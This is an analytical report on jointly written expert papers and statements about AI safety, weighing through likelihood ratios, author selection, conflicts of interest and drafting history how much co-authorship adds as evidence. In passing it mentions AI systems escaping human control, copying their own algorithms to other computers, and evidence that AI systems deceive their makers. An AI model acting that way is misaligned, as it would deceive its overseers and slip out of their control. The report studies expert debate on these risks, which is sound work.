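# Jointly written expert papers and statements on AI safety: what co-authorship across fields adds as evidence

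## The documents, and what their author lists are meant to show

A joint expert document is a paper, statement or research agenda that many experts publish under their names as their shared view. Experts on artificial intelligence have published them regularly since 2023. Most deal with harms of unprecedented scale, such as AI systems permanently escaping human control, and with the research and regulation that might prevent them. Most of the experts are machine-learning researchers, and the rest are economists, lawyers, philosophers, policy scholars and officials. A co-author is listed as a writer of the text, while a signatory endorses a text that others may have written. Many of the documents also have a convener, an organisation that invites the experts, hosts their meeting and usually runs the drafting.

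*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* on 20 May, sets out the dangers its 25 authors expect from advanced AI and a plan for dealing with them. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Another author, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, called it "a consensus paper by leading experts" in the University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. Yet he and his co-authors write in the abstract that there is "a lack of consensus" about how extreme risks from AI arise and how to manage them.

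### Whose consensus?

The abstract is unclear at first because it uses "consensus" both ways. It refers to a "lack of consensus" and, a few sentences later, calls the paper a "short consensus paper".

The two uses of "consensus" are compatible because they refer to different groups. The missing consensus is among AI researchers at large, while "consensus paper" refers to agreement among 25 people. The University of Oxford was describing the second kind when it announced that such a large and international group of experts had never before agreed on priorities for policymakers. That may well be true even if most of the field disagrees with them, and another 25 researchers could in principle have published an opposing consensus paper.

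Consensus in this second sense is slightly odd, because a joint paper's co-authors agree with it more or less by definition. A poll finding that 90% of researchers agree is informative, since the figure could have been 40%. But a byline leaves out anyone who refused to sign, and readers can't tell that anyone did.

The 25 co-authors agreed mostly on what to do, which leaves room for disagreement about what will happen. Bengio and colleagues say they don't know how AI will develop. They favour rules that switch on automatically when AI systems reach certain capabilities, partly because people who disagree about the speed of progress could all accept such rules.

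The organisers of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, also describe the texts that participants sign as consensus statements. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) is a list of research priorities that came out of a conference in Singapore. Its stated aim is to bring together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers", which is a more ambitious claim than saying that the conference participants agreed. Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026) do not use the word "consensus" in their summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. They warn that AI systems able to do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, and on the timing they write only that "some experts think" full automation could come within a few years.

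### The documents since 2015

Two older texts set the pattern. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for research on how to make AI robust and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

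| Date | Document | Convener or publisher | Names | Fields | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Open letter on research priorities | Future of Life Institute | Thousands of signatories | Mainly AI research, with other sciences and industry | Win support for research on robust and beneficial AI |
| May 2023 | One-sentence statement on extinction risk | Center for AI Safety | Hundreds of signatories | AI research, AI companies, other academic fields | Put extinction risk from AI on the public agenda |
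| October 2023 (preprint), May 2024 (*Science*) | Paper by Bengio and colleagues | *Science* | 25 co-authors | Computer science, law, public policy, psychology and economics, history | Describe extreme risks and propose research and regulation |
| October 2023 | IDAIS statement, Oxford | Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang | About 19 signatories | Computer science, law, policy | Call for coordinated global action |
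| March 2024 | IDAIS statement, Beijing | IDAIS, with support from the Safe AI Forum | About 24 signatories | Computer science, governance, AI companies, philosophy | Propose red lines for AI development |
| September 2024 | IDAIS statement, Venice | Safe AI Forum with the Berggruen Institute | About 31 signatories | Computer science, governance, law, former officials | Have states treat AI safety as a global public good |
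| April 2025 | *Singapore Consensus*, first edition | Singapore Conference on AI | More than 100 participants from 11 countries | Technical AI research, AI companies, government, civil society | Set priorities for technical safety research |
| July 2025 | IDAIS statement, Shanghai | Safe AI Forum with two Shanghai institutes | About 32 signatories | Computer science, governance, AI companies | Respond to evidence that AI systems deceive their makers |
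| May 2026 (conference) | *Singapore Consensus*, second edition | Singapore's International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety | More than 100 contributors from 13 countries | As in 2025 | Update the priorities and add guidance on AI agents |
| 28 September 2026 | Paper by Chan and colleagues | Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy | 22 co-authors | Computer science, AI companies, economics, philosophy | Warn of an intelligence explosion and advise governments |

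In the Beijing row, a red line is a capability or behaviour that an AI system should never have or show. The IDAIS figures are counts of the names IDAIS lists under each statement, and copies of the lists differ by a name or two. After the Shanghai meeting, the organisers announced a fifth for early 2026.

Several of the documents came out around diplomatic events. The *Science* paper came out the day before the AI summit in Seoul, and the first IDAIS statement came out just before the summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments first met to discuss the safety of advanced AI.

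The ten groups of experts in the table arrived at a similar worry, but their membership overlaps. Bengio signed, co-wrote or helped to plan every document in the table from 2023 onwards. Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley, co-wrote both papers, signed at IDAIS and was on the committee that planned the 2025 Singapore conference.

### Argued papers, short statements and research agendas

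The table mixes texts that do rather different jobs.

In an argued paper, the authors give their reasons. Bengio and colleagues move from current trends to possible disasters to proposed remedies, citing more than ninety references, and a reader who doubts a step can look it up and reject it. The September 2026 paper is also an argued paper.

A short statement gives conclusions but few of the reasons for them. The extinction sentence contains no argument at all. The IDAIS statements are longer and include specific proposals, but readers still have to look elsewhere for most of the evidence. The names matter more in a short statement because readers have little else to judge it by.

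A research agenda lists problems that deserve study. The *Singapore Consensus* of 2025 groups these problems under assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release, and it excludes policy research. A contributor can support an agenda like this without believing that catastrophe is likely, just as someone can support research on earthquake-proof buildings without expecting an earthquake next year. The 2015 letter was a short statement with a research agenda attached.

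All of these differ from a survey, in which researchers ask a sample of people the same questions and report how many gave each answer. They also differ from a government-mandated assessment, in which governments choose the task and commission experts to review the evidence.

Some work falls between a jointly written paper and a survey. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers on roughly the question that Chan and colleagues took up later that year. The interviews are not a random-sample survey, but they record disagreements, which a paper with 25 co-authors usually doesn't. David Krueger is also a co-author of the *Science* paper.

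The main government-mandated assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. According to *Final report of the IPCC of AI*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Bletchley summit set up a panel of 96 experts for it, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the first full report ran to 300 pages in January 2025. The Singapore documents also have ties to government. They draw on the International AI Safety Report, and staff of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, helped coordinate the writing. But the 2025 contributors spoke "in their individual capacities", and no government had to approve the result.

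### What the names could add

The people who publicise these documents clearly expect the names to matter. For the *Science* paper, the University of Oxford gave journalists a list of "notable co-authors" that included the world's most-cited computer scientist, the world's most-cited economist and people who had written standard textbooks. Two years later, a Hungarian news report, Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), covered the paper by Chan and colleagues. Its writer admitted that similar warnings were already familiar but said the author list gave this one special weight.

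Is that right? The standard tool for such questions is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. It tells a reader how far to move:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{odds before}$$

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a reader gives some claim about AI a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. Then 25 experts publish a paper endorsing it. If such a paper had a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false, the likelihood ratio is 60/30 = 2. The odds rise to 2 to 4, so the reader should now give the claim about a 33% chance. But these experts might have been quite likely to publish the paper even if the claim were false. If the second figure is 50%, the ratio is 1.2 and the reader should move only to about 23%. At a ratio of 1, the paper is no evidence and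 the reader should stay at 20%.

The authors' prestige matters as evidence only if prestigious people are less likely to endorse the claim when it is false.

There is a complication for argued papers. A reader of the *Science* paper gets the arguments and the names in one package, and it would be a mistake to count the same thing twice. If the co-authors believe the conclusion purely because of the arguments in the paper, and the reader has checked those arguments just as well as they did, the names add nothing. They add something if the co-authors know things that didn't make it onto the page, or if they are better than the reader at spotting where such arguments go wrong. So the ratio that matters is the one for the names *given* the arguments:

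$$\frac{P(\text{names} \mid \text{claim true, arguments read})}{P(\text{names} \mid \text{claim false, arguments read})}$$

Three further terms describe how many names from several fields combine.

- **Dependence** is the tendency of experts to be right or wrong together because they share data, training, sources or incentives.
- **Coverage** means that experts from each field vouch for a different part of an argument, as when a computer scientist answers for what AI systems can do and an economist for how that would affect the speed of research.
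- **Convergence** means that experts from several fields reach the same claim from different evidence.

People have given, or acted on, quite different answers about what a list of names from several fields should add for someone who has already weighed the arguments.

Qubit treats the names as strong evidence. On this view, researchers with reputations to lose don't lightly sign up to claims about human extinction, and their agreement is stronger evidence when it includes employees of rival companies and professors from unrelated fields. Other writers use the names in a similar way. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), a paper on safeguards for automated AI research, cites a 2024 warning by "international scientists, including Turing Award recipients", apparently the IDAIS statement from Beijing. Journalists sometimes single out one person. Olson (2026), in *"Window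 for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, called Hinton's participation in the September 2026 paper noteworthy because he helped found the field, but added that he had been giving similar warnings for years. Those earlier warnings make his participation weaker evidence, because an endorsement that everyone could have predicted has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

A sceptic could argue that the names are weak evidence because the organisers invited people who were likely to agree, the co-authors had read the same papers and talked to one another, and readers can assess the arguments themselves. The affiliations may also suggest more institutional backing than there is. OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic are among the co-authors of the September 2026 paper, but Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that the authors wrote in a personal capacity.

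The names may instead be mainly a political signal. A minister considering whether to regulate AI needs to know if serious people will defend the decision in public. A long list of prize-winners shows that they will, whether or not it makes the underlying claim more probable. The IDAIS organisers seem to have had such an audience in mind. IDAIS reports that in Beijing and again in Shanghai, the scientists took their statement directly to senior Chinese officials and company executives.

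A joint document also helps the people named on it to coordinate. A researcher in Beijing and another in California may each privately favour a limit on AI development, but neither can do much about it until they know that the other will say so openly. Rival companies have a similar problem with safety research. The *Singapore Consensus* compares them to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about aviation safety. Its agreed list of problems is meant to show AI developers where they could do the same.

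## How the authors are chosen

How much a joint document should change a reader's mind depends partly on how its authors were chosen. Organisers who can keep asking until 25 people agree will nearly always get 25 names, but they might not if they had to accept whatever answers 30 randomly picked people gave. There is no sign that anyone picked these documents' authors at random, and most of the choosing happened in private.

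### Who does the inviting

Singapore's government organised the two conferences behind the *Singapore Consensus*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a secretariat from three organisations: the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, and the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter of 2015. These organisations employed five of the seven people who coordinated the writing.

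A steering committee of 14 oversees the secretariat. It grew out of the planning committee of eight that *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) lists for the first edition, and all eight stayed on. The six new members include Lee Wan Sie of IMDA, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large AI developers set up. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was already a member, so each organisation in the secretariat now has a seat on the committee.

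Neither edition explains how the organisers chose whom to invite. Presumably, as at most conferences, committee members suggested people whose work they knew and the host added officials and local researchers. The names fit that guess. At least 21 of the 94 people listed as ordinary contributors in 2026 (excluding the committee, writers and secretariat) worked at Singaporean institutions, a lot for a country of about six million.

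IDAIS is a smaller operation. Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting, and the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, has run the later ones with partner institutions. The signatories had agreed to travel to a meeting about the dangers of advanced AI, so they had shown some sympathy with the cause before anyone asked them to sign a statement.

Bengio and colleagues don't say in the *Science* paper who organised or funded it, or how the 25 of them came together. The best clue is an asterisk beside the last two names in the byline, Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, who were much less famous than most of their co-authors. They may well have run the project and recruited the others. Mindermann later coordinated the writing of both Singapore documents.

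The September 2026 paper looks similar. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published it, but the first author, Alan Chan, works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit. In the acknowledgements of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, he and his co-authors thank "many GovAI staff" for feedback. A small group of governance researchers most likely started the paper and then approached the Turing Award winners and company executives.

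Who paid for these documents is harder to trace than who was invited. IMDA's staff are on a government payroll, so the Singaporean public paid for at least part of the Singapore documents, but their opening pages list no sponsors. The contributors include two people who help distribute money for AI safety research, Michael Belinsky of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences in 2025 and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a prominent donor, in 2026. That doesn't mean either of them paid for a conference. Funders matter here mainly because they decide which organisations exist to convene experts. If a donor supports only groups that are worried about AI, those groups will tend to invite worried experts, so the donor can influence the text without editing it.

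### Who is on the lists

None of the documents breaks down its authors by field, and their author lists give employers but not disciplines. The counts in this section were made for this report by assigning each person a field based on their career, which involved some judgement.

Nineteen of the 25 *Science* authors work in computing. The other six come from outside it, with one or two people per field: the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the public policy scholar Lan Xue, the policy researcher Ashwin Acharya of the think tank RAND, the law and economics professor Gillian Hadfield, and Qiqi Gao of the East China University of Political Science and Law.

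The 25 authors are spread over six countries, and four of them work in China. But 16 come from four universities: five from Berkeley, four each from Toronto and Oxford, and three from Tsinghua. Colleagues inviting colleagues would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if the organisers simply wanted the most eminent people, who cluster in a few places.

GovAI's page for *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* names 12 of the 22 co-authors and covers the rest with "et al." Seven of the 12 are computer scientists. The others are the philosopher Hilary Greaves, the economists Anton Korinek and Sam Manning, the lawyer Christoph Winter, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who works mostly on policy. The share from outside computer science is higher than in the *Science* paper, which suits the subject because the argument depends partly on how quickly extra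 research labour produces progress, a question economists have studied in other industries. The 12 may not be typical of the 22, though, because whoever shortened the list presumably kept the names readers would recognise.

The Singapore lists are much broader in one respect and narrower in another. By employer, the 94 ordinary contributors of 2026 divide as follows:

| Employer | Contributors |
|---|---|
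| Non-profits, think tanks and similar groups | 35 |
| Companies | 22 |
| Governments, international bodies and state-backed laboratories | 20 |
| Universities and academic institutes | 17 |

The 94 include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Fourteen work for Chinese companies, universities or state institutes. The group also includes officials from the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Neither argued paper has nearly as wide a range of countries and sectors.

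The participants come from 13 countries, but their expertise is less varied. Almost all of the 17 academics seem to work on computing or AI, and none seems to be mainly an economist, philosopher or lawyer. Nine of the 14 steering committee members are computer scientists, and one of the other five, Tegmark, is a physicist who now studies AI. People with other backgrounds mostly come from policy organisations and government offices. The organisers chose to list technical research problems and leave out policy research, so they invited people who know about technical problems.

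About two-thirds of the 35 people from non-profits work for groups whose main purpose is to reduce the risks of AI, such as the Center for AI Safety, SaferAI and ControlAI. People who have chosen a career in AI safety will say that AI safety research is important whether or not it is, so their endorsement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. They may still be right, and they may know more about the subject than anybody else.

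Counts by employer also go out of date quickly, so sorting the same people into "academics" and "industry" can give different results depending on the document used. Dan Hendrycks is listed under Elon Musk's xAI in 2025 and under the Center for AI Safety in 2026. Tegmark's listing changes from MIT to the Future of Life Institute. Dawn Song is listed at Berkeley in the Singapore document of July 2026, but Qubit's article on the September paper described her as a vice-president for AI research at Meta.

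### The people who said no

Suppose that 5,000 researchers know enough about AI to have a view on some claim. 60% of them would sign a paper endorsing the claim if it were true, and 40% would if it were false. These invented figures are generous to the experts, since they make each researcher's opinion some evidence about the claim.

Suppose organisers want 25 names for a paper, and the field has 5,000 researchers. If the paper's claim is true, 3,000 of them would be willing to sign, and if it is false, 2,000 would. The organisers are almost certain to find 25 names either way, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the signed paper is almost no evidence for the claim. Readers learn only that at least 25 of the 5,000 researchers agree, which they could already have assumed.

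Now suppose that the organisers pick 30 researchers at random, ask each of them once, and report that 25 signed and five refused. If the researchers judge independently, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.6^{25} \times 0.4^{5}}{0.4^{25} \times 0.6^{5}} = 1.5^{20} \approx 3{,}300$$

Each signature multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and each refusal divides it by 1.5, so the five refusals cancel five signatures and leave 20. A reader who started at 20% should now be almost certain.

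The published page could show the same title, text and 25 names in both cases. The number of refusals differs, and the result is extremely sensitive to it. In the table, the 25 signatures and the random invitations stay fixed, and only the number of people the organisers asked changes.

| People asked | Refusals | Likelihood ratio | A reader at 20% should move to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | about 25,000 | 99.98% |
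| 30 | 5 | about 3,300 | 99.9% |
| 40 | 15 | about 58 | 94% |
| 50 | 25 | 1 | 20% |
| 60 | 35 | about 1/58 | 0.4% |

In the bottom row, 25 distinguished experts endorsed the claim, but 35 equally good experts declined to, so the reader should nearly rule it out.

These numbers shouldn't be taken literally. The very large and very small ones assume that experts' judgements are independent, which they rarely are. The table also counts a refusal as a vote against the claim, but people may refuse because they are busy, because their employer won't let them sign, or because they agree about the danger but dislike one of the policy proposals. Suppose that for such reasons only 30% would sign if the claim is true, and 20% if it is false. A signature still multiplies the ratio by 1.5, but a refusal now multiplies it by 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. If the organisers asked 80 people and got 25 signatures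 and 55 refusals, the ratio would still be about 16.

Real organisers also invite people they expect to agree, partly out of politeness and partly because they have a deadline. Suppose these invitees would sign with a probability of 95% if the claim is true and 90% if it is false. Then even 25 signatures from 25 invitations would give a likelihood ratio of only about 3.9. A single refusal would roughly halve it, since refusals from likely supporters are twice as probable if the claim is false. Three refusals would bring it below 1. So when organisers approach their allies, readers would learn most from knowing whether any refused, but they aren't told.

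Neither the *Science* paper nor GovAI's announcement of the September 2026 paper mentions anyone who declined to be an author. In the Singapore documents, the organisers describe the people listed as conference participants "who contributed", and they give attendance only as "more than 100". Readers therefore can't tell whether anyone attended, disliked the draft and asked to stay off the list.

Organisers could easily state how many people they asked and how many declined, without naming anybody. Survey researchers routinely do this when they report a response rate. The figure would be more useful to readers than another ten names, although one like "25 of 70" would look awkward in a press release, and organisers would have to decide whether an unanswered email counts as a refusal.

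In the meantime, a reader can sometimes work out part of the missing number by looking at a group that nobody assembled with the claim in mind. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, and journalists often call them the godfathers of AI. Two of them co-wrote the September 2026 paper. LeCun took no part in writing it, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, a Romanian report based on the *Guardian*'s coverage. The report does not state whether anyone asked him to. If someone did and he refused, the invented 60% and 40% figures would give a ratio of 1.5 for the three together. Even that is too high, because all three had made their general views on AI risk public years earlier, which made the outcome predictable.

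### Company employees and other interests

Four of the 12 co-authors named on GovAI's page work for AI developers: Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI, Clark at Anthropic, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and, if Qubit's description is right, Song at Meta. Should their names count for more or less than the professors'?

The argument for giving more weight to co-authors who work at AI companies is that they are speaking against their employers' apparent interests. The paper's proposals include auditors inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI capabilities grow and a way for the authorities to shut down dangerous experiments. All of these would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic. People don't usually ask the government to slow down the firm that pays them, and when they do, it suggests that they have seen something that worries them. Company scientists are also among the few people who have seen how much AI research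 is already done by AI systems.

Critics of the companies reply that alarm can be good for business. Investors will want a share of a product that might cause the most consequential technological change in history. Strict rules may also protect established firms from competitors that can't afford compliance departments.

The two arguments imply different ratios. A scientist whose employer would lose from regulation might sign with a probability of 30% if the danger is real and 10% if it isn't, a ratio of 3. If her employer would gain from the alarm, the probabilities might be 50% and 40%, a ratio of 1.25. (These numbers are also made up.) Both signatures are evidence for the claim, but the first is much stronger evidence.

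Whether signing goes against an AI company employee's interests depends on the proposal. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI gave up little by endorsing embedded auditors because, according to HotNews.ro, both companies had already agreed to let independent evaluators examine their models. A speed limit on capabilities would restrict the companies more, but it would also bind their competitors, and a company that is ahead might be happy for the whole field to slow down together. Signing would be more clearly against interest if the proposal were for the signatory's own company to stop first.

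The *Science* authors at least tried to avoid protecting established firms. They want regulators to concentrate on the few most powerful systems, which companies train on billion-dollar supercomputers, and to spare small, predictable models from bureaucracy. Such rules would hardly affect start-ups that build ordinary products, but they would certainly affect a newcomer trying to catch up with the leading developers. The authors also ask regulators to protect low-risk academic research, which many of them are employed to do.

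No *Science* author lists a company affiliation in the byline, but the acknowledgements disclose that at least seven of the 25 had ties to technology companies. Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan joined it after the manuscript was written. Hadfield had advised OpenAI until 2023. Pieter Abbeel, Trevor Darrell, Song and Shai Shalev-Shwartz had co-founded or held senior roles in other technology companies. Most of these other companies, such as the driver-assistance company Mobileye, were not building the systems that the paper is about, so it is hard to tell how the ties would influence their founders' views.

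Disclaimers don't help much with any of this. The company scientists and the Singapore contributors all signed in a personal capacity, so their signatures don't represent company policy. But Pachocki still works for OpenAI and presumably wants it to do well. A scientist whose honest opinion would seriously embarrass her employer may also decide not to sign, which would leave only company employees whose opinions their employers can tolerate.

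The problem takes a different form in Singapore, where the conveners set out to find research that rival companies could share without losing much. Casper and Mindermann also argue that doubts about safety are holding back AI adoption, and that better safety research would therefore help sell it. An employee of Alibaba or Anthropic can sign that without conflict with their employer, so their signature is weak evidence of how dangerous they think AI is. It is better evidence that the listed research would be useful, because employees are well placed to know what their companies' safety teams are missing.

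Many of the academics who sign these documents have a conflict of interest, though commentators tend to treat them as neutral and look for conflicts among the company employees. Bengio and colleagues call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The Singapore organisers say they want to drive investment in AI safety research. Many of the people making these requests do such research, or would be well placed to start if it were funded. This is normal in science, as when oncologists say that cancer research needs more funding, and it doesn't make the request wrong. But a researcher's support for more research in their own field is weak evidence that the field deserves it. Professors whose own work would gain nothing from a safety budget, like Kahneman or Harari, provide better evidence on this point, though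 they are less able to judge which research is promising.

### Who is missing

Some critics object mainly that whole communities are missing from the lists, a general complaint that is older than most of these documents. In a 2023 editorial in *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that the mainly technical agenda of AI safety was inadequate, because the dangers of AI depend on the people and institutions that use it as well as on the software. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, described the field as a close community with roots in effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. In their account, people in the field form shared beliefs through the same web forums, career advice, forecasts and prize competitions.

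The author lists give this criticism some support. The *Science* paper lists social injustice, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance among the dangers of AI, but none of its 25 authors is a sociologist or is known mainly for studying discrimination by algorithms. If researchers in those areas think the focus on extreme risks is misguided, the organisers' choice of authors ensured that the paper would not reflect that view.

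The choice of authors affects how much their agreement counts as evidence. Suppose there are two lists of 25 people who all endorse the same claim. Everyone on the first list came up through the same forums and fellowships, while half the people on the second had spent years arguing that talk of extinction was a distraction. Agreement on the second list would be far more surprising if the claim were false, so it would be far stronger evidence. A convener who leaves out the likely critics makes the document easier to finish but loses most of the evidence the names could have added.

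Bengio and colleagues anticipated some of this. They write that dealing with present harms and preparing for future ones "is not a question of either/or", list bias mitigation among their research priorities, and cite work by researchers who concentrate on current harms, including a policy brief by the AI Now Institute. This is a fair answer to the charge that they ignored present harms, but a weaker one to the charge about authorship, because the people they cite had no say in the text and might disagree with how it uses their work.

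A convener could also reply that a joint paper doesn't have to represent every view. Its authors must share enough premises to write something coherent, the convener might say, and people who think AI will never become dangerously capable can hardly help plan for the day when it does. This seems a good reason to choose like-minded authors, but a convener who gives it concedes that their agreement can't show what experts in general believe.

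The Singapore conveners have moved some way towards the critics. Their lists include Rumman Chowdhury, known for her research on algorithmic bias, in both years, and Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, which studies technology and society in India, in 2026. The contents have broadened more than the list of contributors. The second edition adds society's resilience to AI as a fourth main topic, and gives new attention to fake sexual images, child safety and suicides that involved chatbots. Casper and Mindermann call for real-world trials of how AI systems affect users' mental health, with a cautious rollout modelled on clinical trials, but none of the 94 ordinary contributors gives a hospital, a medical school or a child-protection organisation as their employer.

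## How the text is drafted and agreed

Once the organisers have their experts, they need a text that all of them will accept. They can persuade the doubters or keep changing the wording until nobody objects. Agreement among 25 people is better evidence if they reached it after hearing the arguments than if they reached it by deleting the sentences they disputed, though the published document may look the same either way.

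### Singapore: a draft and rounds of comments

The Singapore organisers describe their procedure in only one paragraph, but in more detail than the others. The planning committee for the 2025 *Singapore Consensus* began with a consultation draft that drew on the International AI Safety Report and at least 13 other sources, including work by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The organisers sent the draft to everyone attending the conference on 26 April and collected comments in writing and in person. They published the text after "several rounds of updates".

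The 2026 edition started from the 2025 text and followed nearly the same steps. The organisers sent the new draft to the steering committee and all the participants, who met for two days in May, and the final version came out in July. The senior scientists on the committee, who were officially responsible for the first draft in 2025, appear in 2026 among the people who received the draft. Casper and Mindermann share the new title of "lead writer" with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI.

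Neither account of the process mentions a vote, a threshold for agreement or a participant who disagreed. The accounts also don't include how many people commented or how the writers handled conflicting comments.

Starting from a full draft saves a lot of time but favours whatever is already in it. A participant who wants to remove a topic has to argue against a finished section, possibly with its author in the room. Adding a topic is easier. The 2025 organisers write that they tried to be inclusive of "research topic suggestions" from academia, industry and civil society. Including more topics is a convenient way to settle arguments about priorities. If one researcher wants to study the inner workings of AI models, and another thinks this is a dead end and would rather prove mathematically that software behaves correctly, the writers can list both topics. Both researchers then have little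 reason to complain, although they still disagree.

The International AI Safety Report makes a weaker claim about agreement than the Singapore documents that draw on it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) was meant to identify areas of scientific consensus and disagreement. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the views of its chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. Bengio, as chair, takes ultimate responsibility for the text, so its publication doesn't show that everyone agreed with it.

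Singapore's claims of agreement are stronger in descriptions of the 2025 document than in the document itself. The document lists more than 100 participants "in attendance for discussion and feedback". In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article for the OECD's AI website, officials from Singapore's IMDA call the result the "shared priorities of over 100 AI experts". According to the conference's web page, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the document "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus". An organiser who wanted to find out whether there was a consensus would have planned the meeting differently, for instance by asking participants to rank the topics before showing them a draft.

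The sentence stating the organisers' aim also changed between the editions. In 2025 they hoped to "facilitate meaningful conversations between AI scientists and AI policymakers", and in 2026 they hoped to "highlight points of widespread agreement between AI scientists and AI policymakers". The description of the process doesn't explain the change. There may well have been more agreement in 2026, but the organisers don't report measuring it in either year.

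### IDAIS: a closed meeting and a negotiated statement

Outsiders know much less about how the IDAIS statements are drafted. The scientists meet in private for a few days, and IDAIS then publishes a text with a list of names, but no drafts or minutes. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, reprints the recommendations of the 2024 Venice meeting in full and describes them as the "most substantive consensus so far". He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting, but he doesn't report who wrote the first draft or what the participants argued about.

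The secrecy is reasonable because a scientist from Beijing or California can more easily raise doubts about their own government's policy if no journalist is listening. A verbatim record would probably make the discussion worse. Gardels compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons.

The Venice text shows some signs of negotiation, particularly in its verbs. The signatories write that states *should* make developers test their systems regularly and give outside auditors access. They also want developers to submit a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. But they write only that states *could* require independent experts to approve the safety case of a very capable system before the developer trains it further or releases it. Such a rule would give outsiders a veto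 over a company's most valuable product, so some signatories may have insisted on the weaker verb. This is a guess, and the drafters may simply have been less sure that the rule would work.

The statement's wording on timing is equally broad. Its signatories write that experts agree AI systems surpassing human intelligence are likely "in the coming decades", and that many expect them "imminently". Someone who expects them in 2027 and someone who expects them in 2050 can both sign this. The signatories then ask states to prepare "regardless of their development timescale", so they don't have to settle when such systems will arrive.

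### From preprint to *Science*

The *Science* paper is the easiest to check, because its authors published earlier versions. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) first appeared in October 2023 with 24 authors. They revised it before the *Science* version came out, by which time the computer scientist Trevor Darrell had joined and the number of references had grown from about 60 to 95.

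| Subject | October 2023 | Later wording | Where it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping advanced AI under control | "will pose unprecedented control challenges" | "may soon pose unprecedented control challenges" | *Science* version |
| AI systems spreading to other computers | "could copy their algorithms" | "might copy their algorithms" | Revised preprint |
| What governments must be prepared to do | "pause development" | "halt their development and deployment" | Revised preprint |
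| Bias in AI systems | Not on the list of research priorities | On the list, as "Inclusive AI development" | Revised preprint |

The predictions became more cautious while the demands on governments became tougher. This is consistent with a group that agreed more on what to do than on how likely a disaster is, since even someone who thinks a disaster fairly unlikely may want the government to be able to stop it. The authors added the item on bias late, and it is part of their answer to critics concerned with present harms.

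Changing "will" to "may soon" made the sentence less certain about whether there will be a problem but more specific about when, so it weakened the claim less than it seems to. The October version referred to "advanced autonomous AI systems", whenever those might arrive, and a person who expected them in fifty years could have accepted it.

The abstract changed too. The version quoted at the start of the report comes from the authors' own copy of the final paper. In it, Bengio and colleagues call the paper a "short consensus paper" and report a lack of consensus about how the risks arise. RAND, where one of the authors works, posted the abstract with the journal reference. In that version, they no longer call it a consensus paper, and they limit the lack of consensus to how to manage the risks. Perhaps an editor just wanted a shorter abstract, but people who read only the RAND version learn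 of less disagreement.

None of this shows who asked for the changes. It could have been a co-author, an editor, a reviewer or a critic who had read the preprint.

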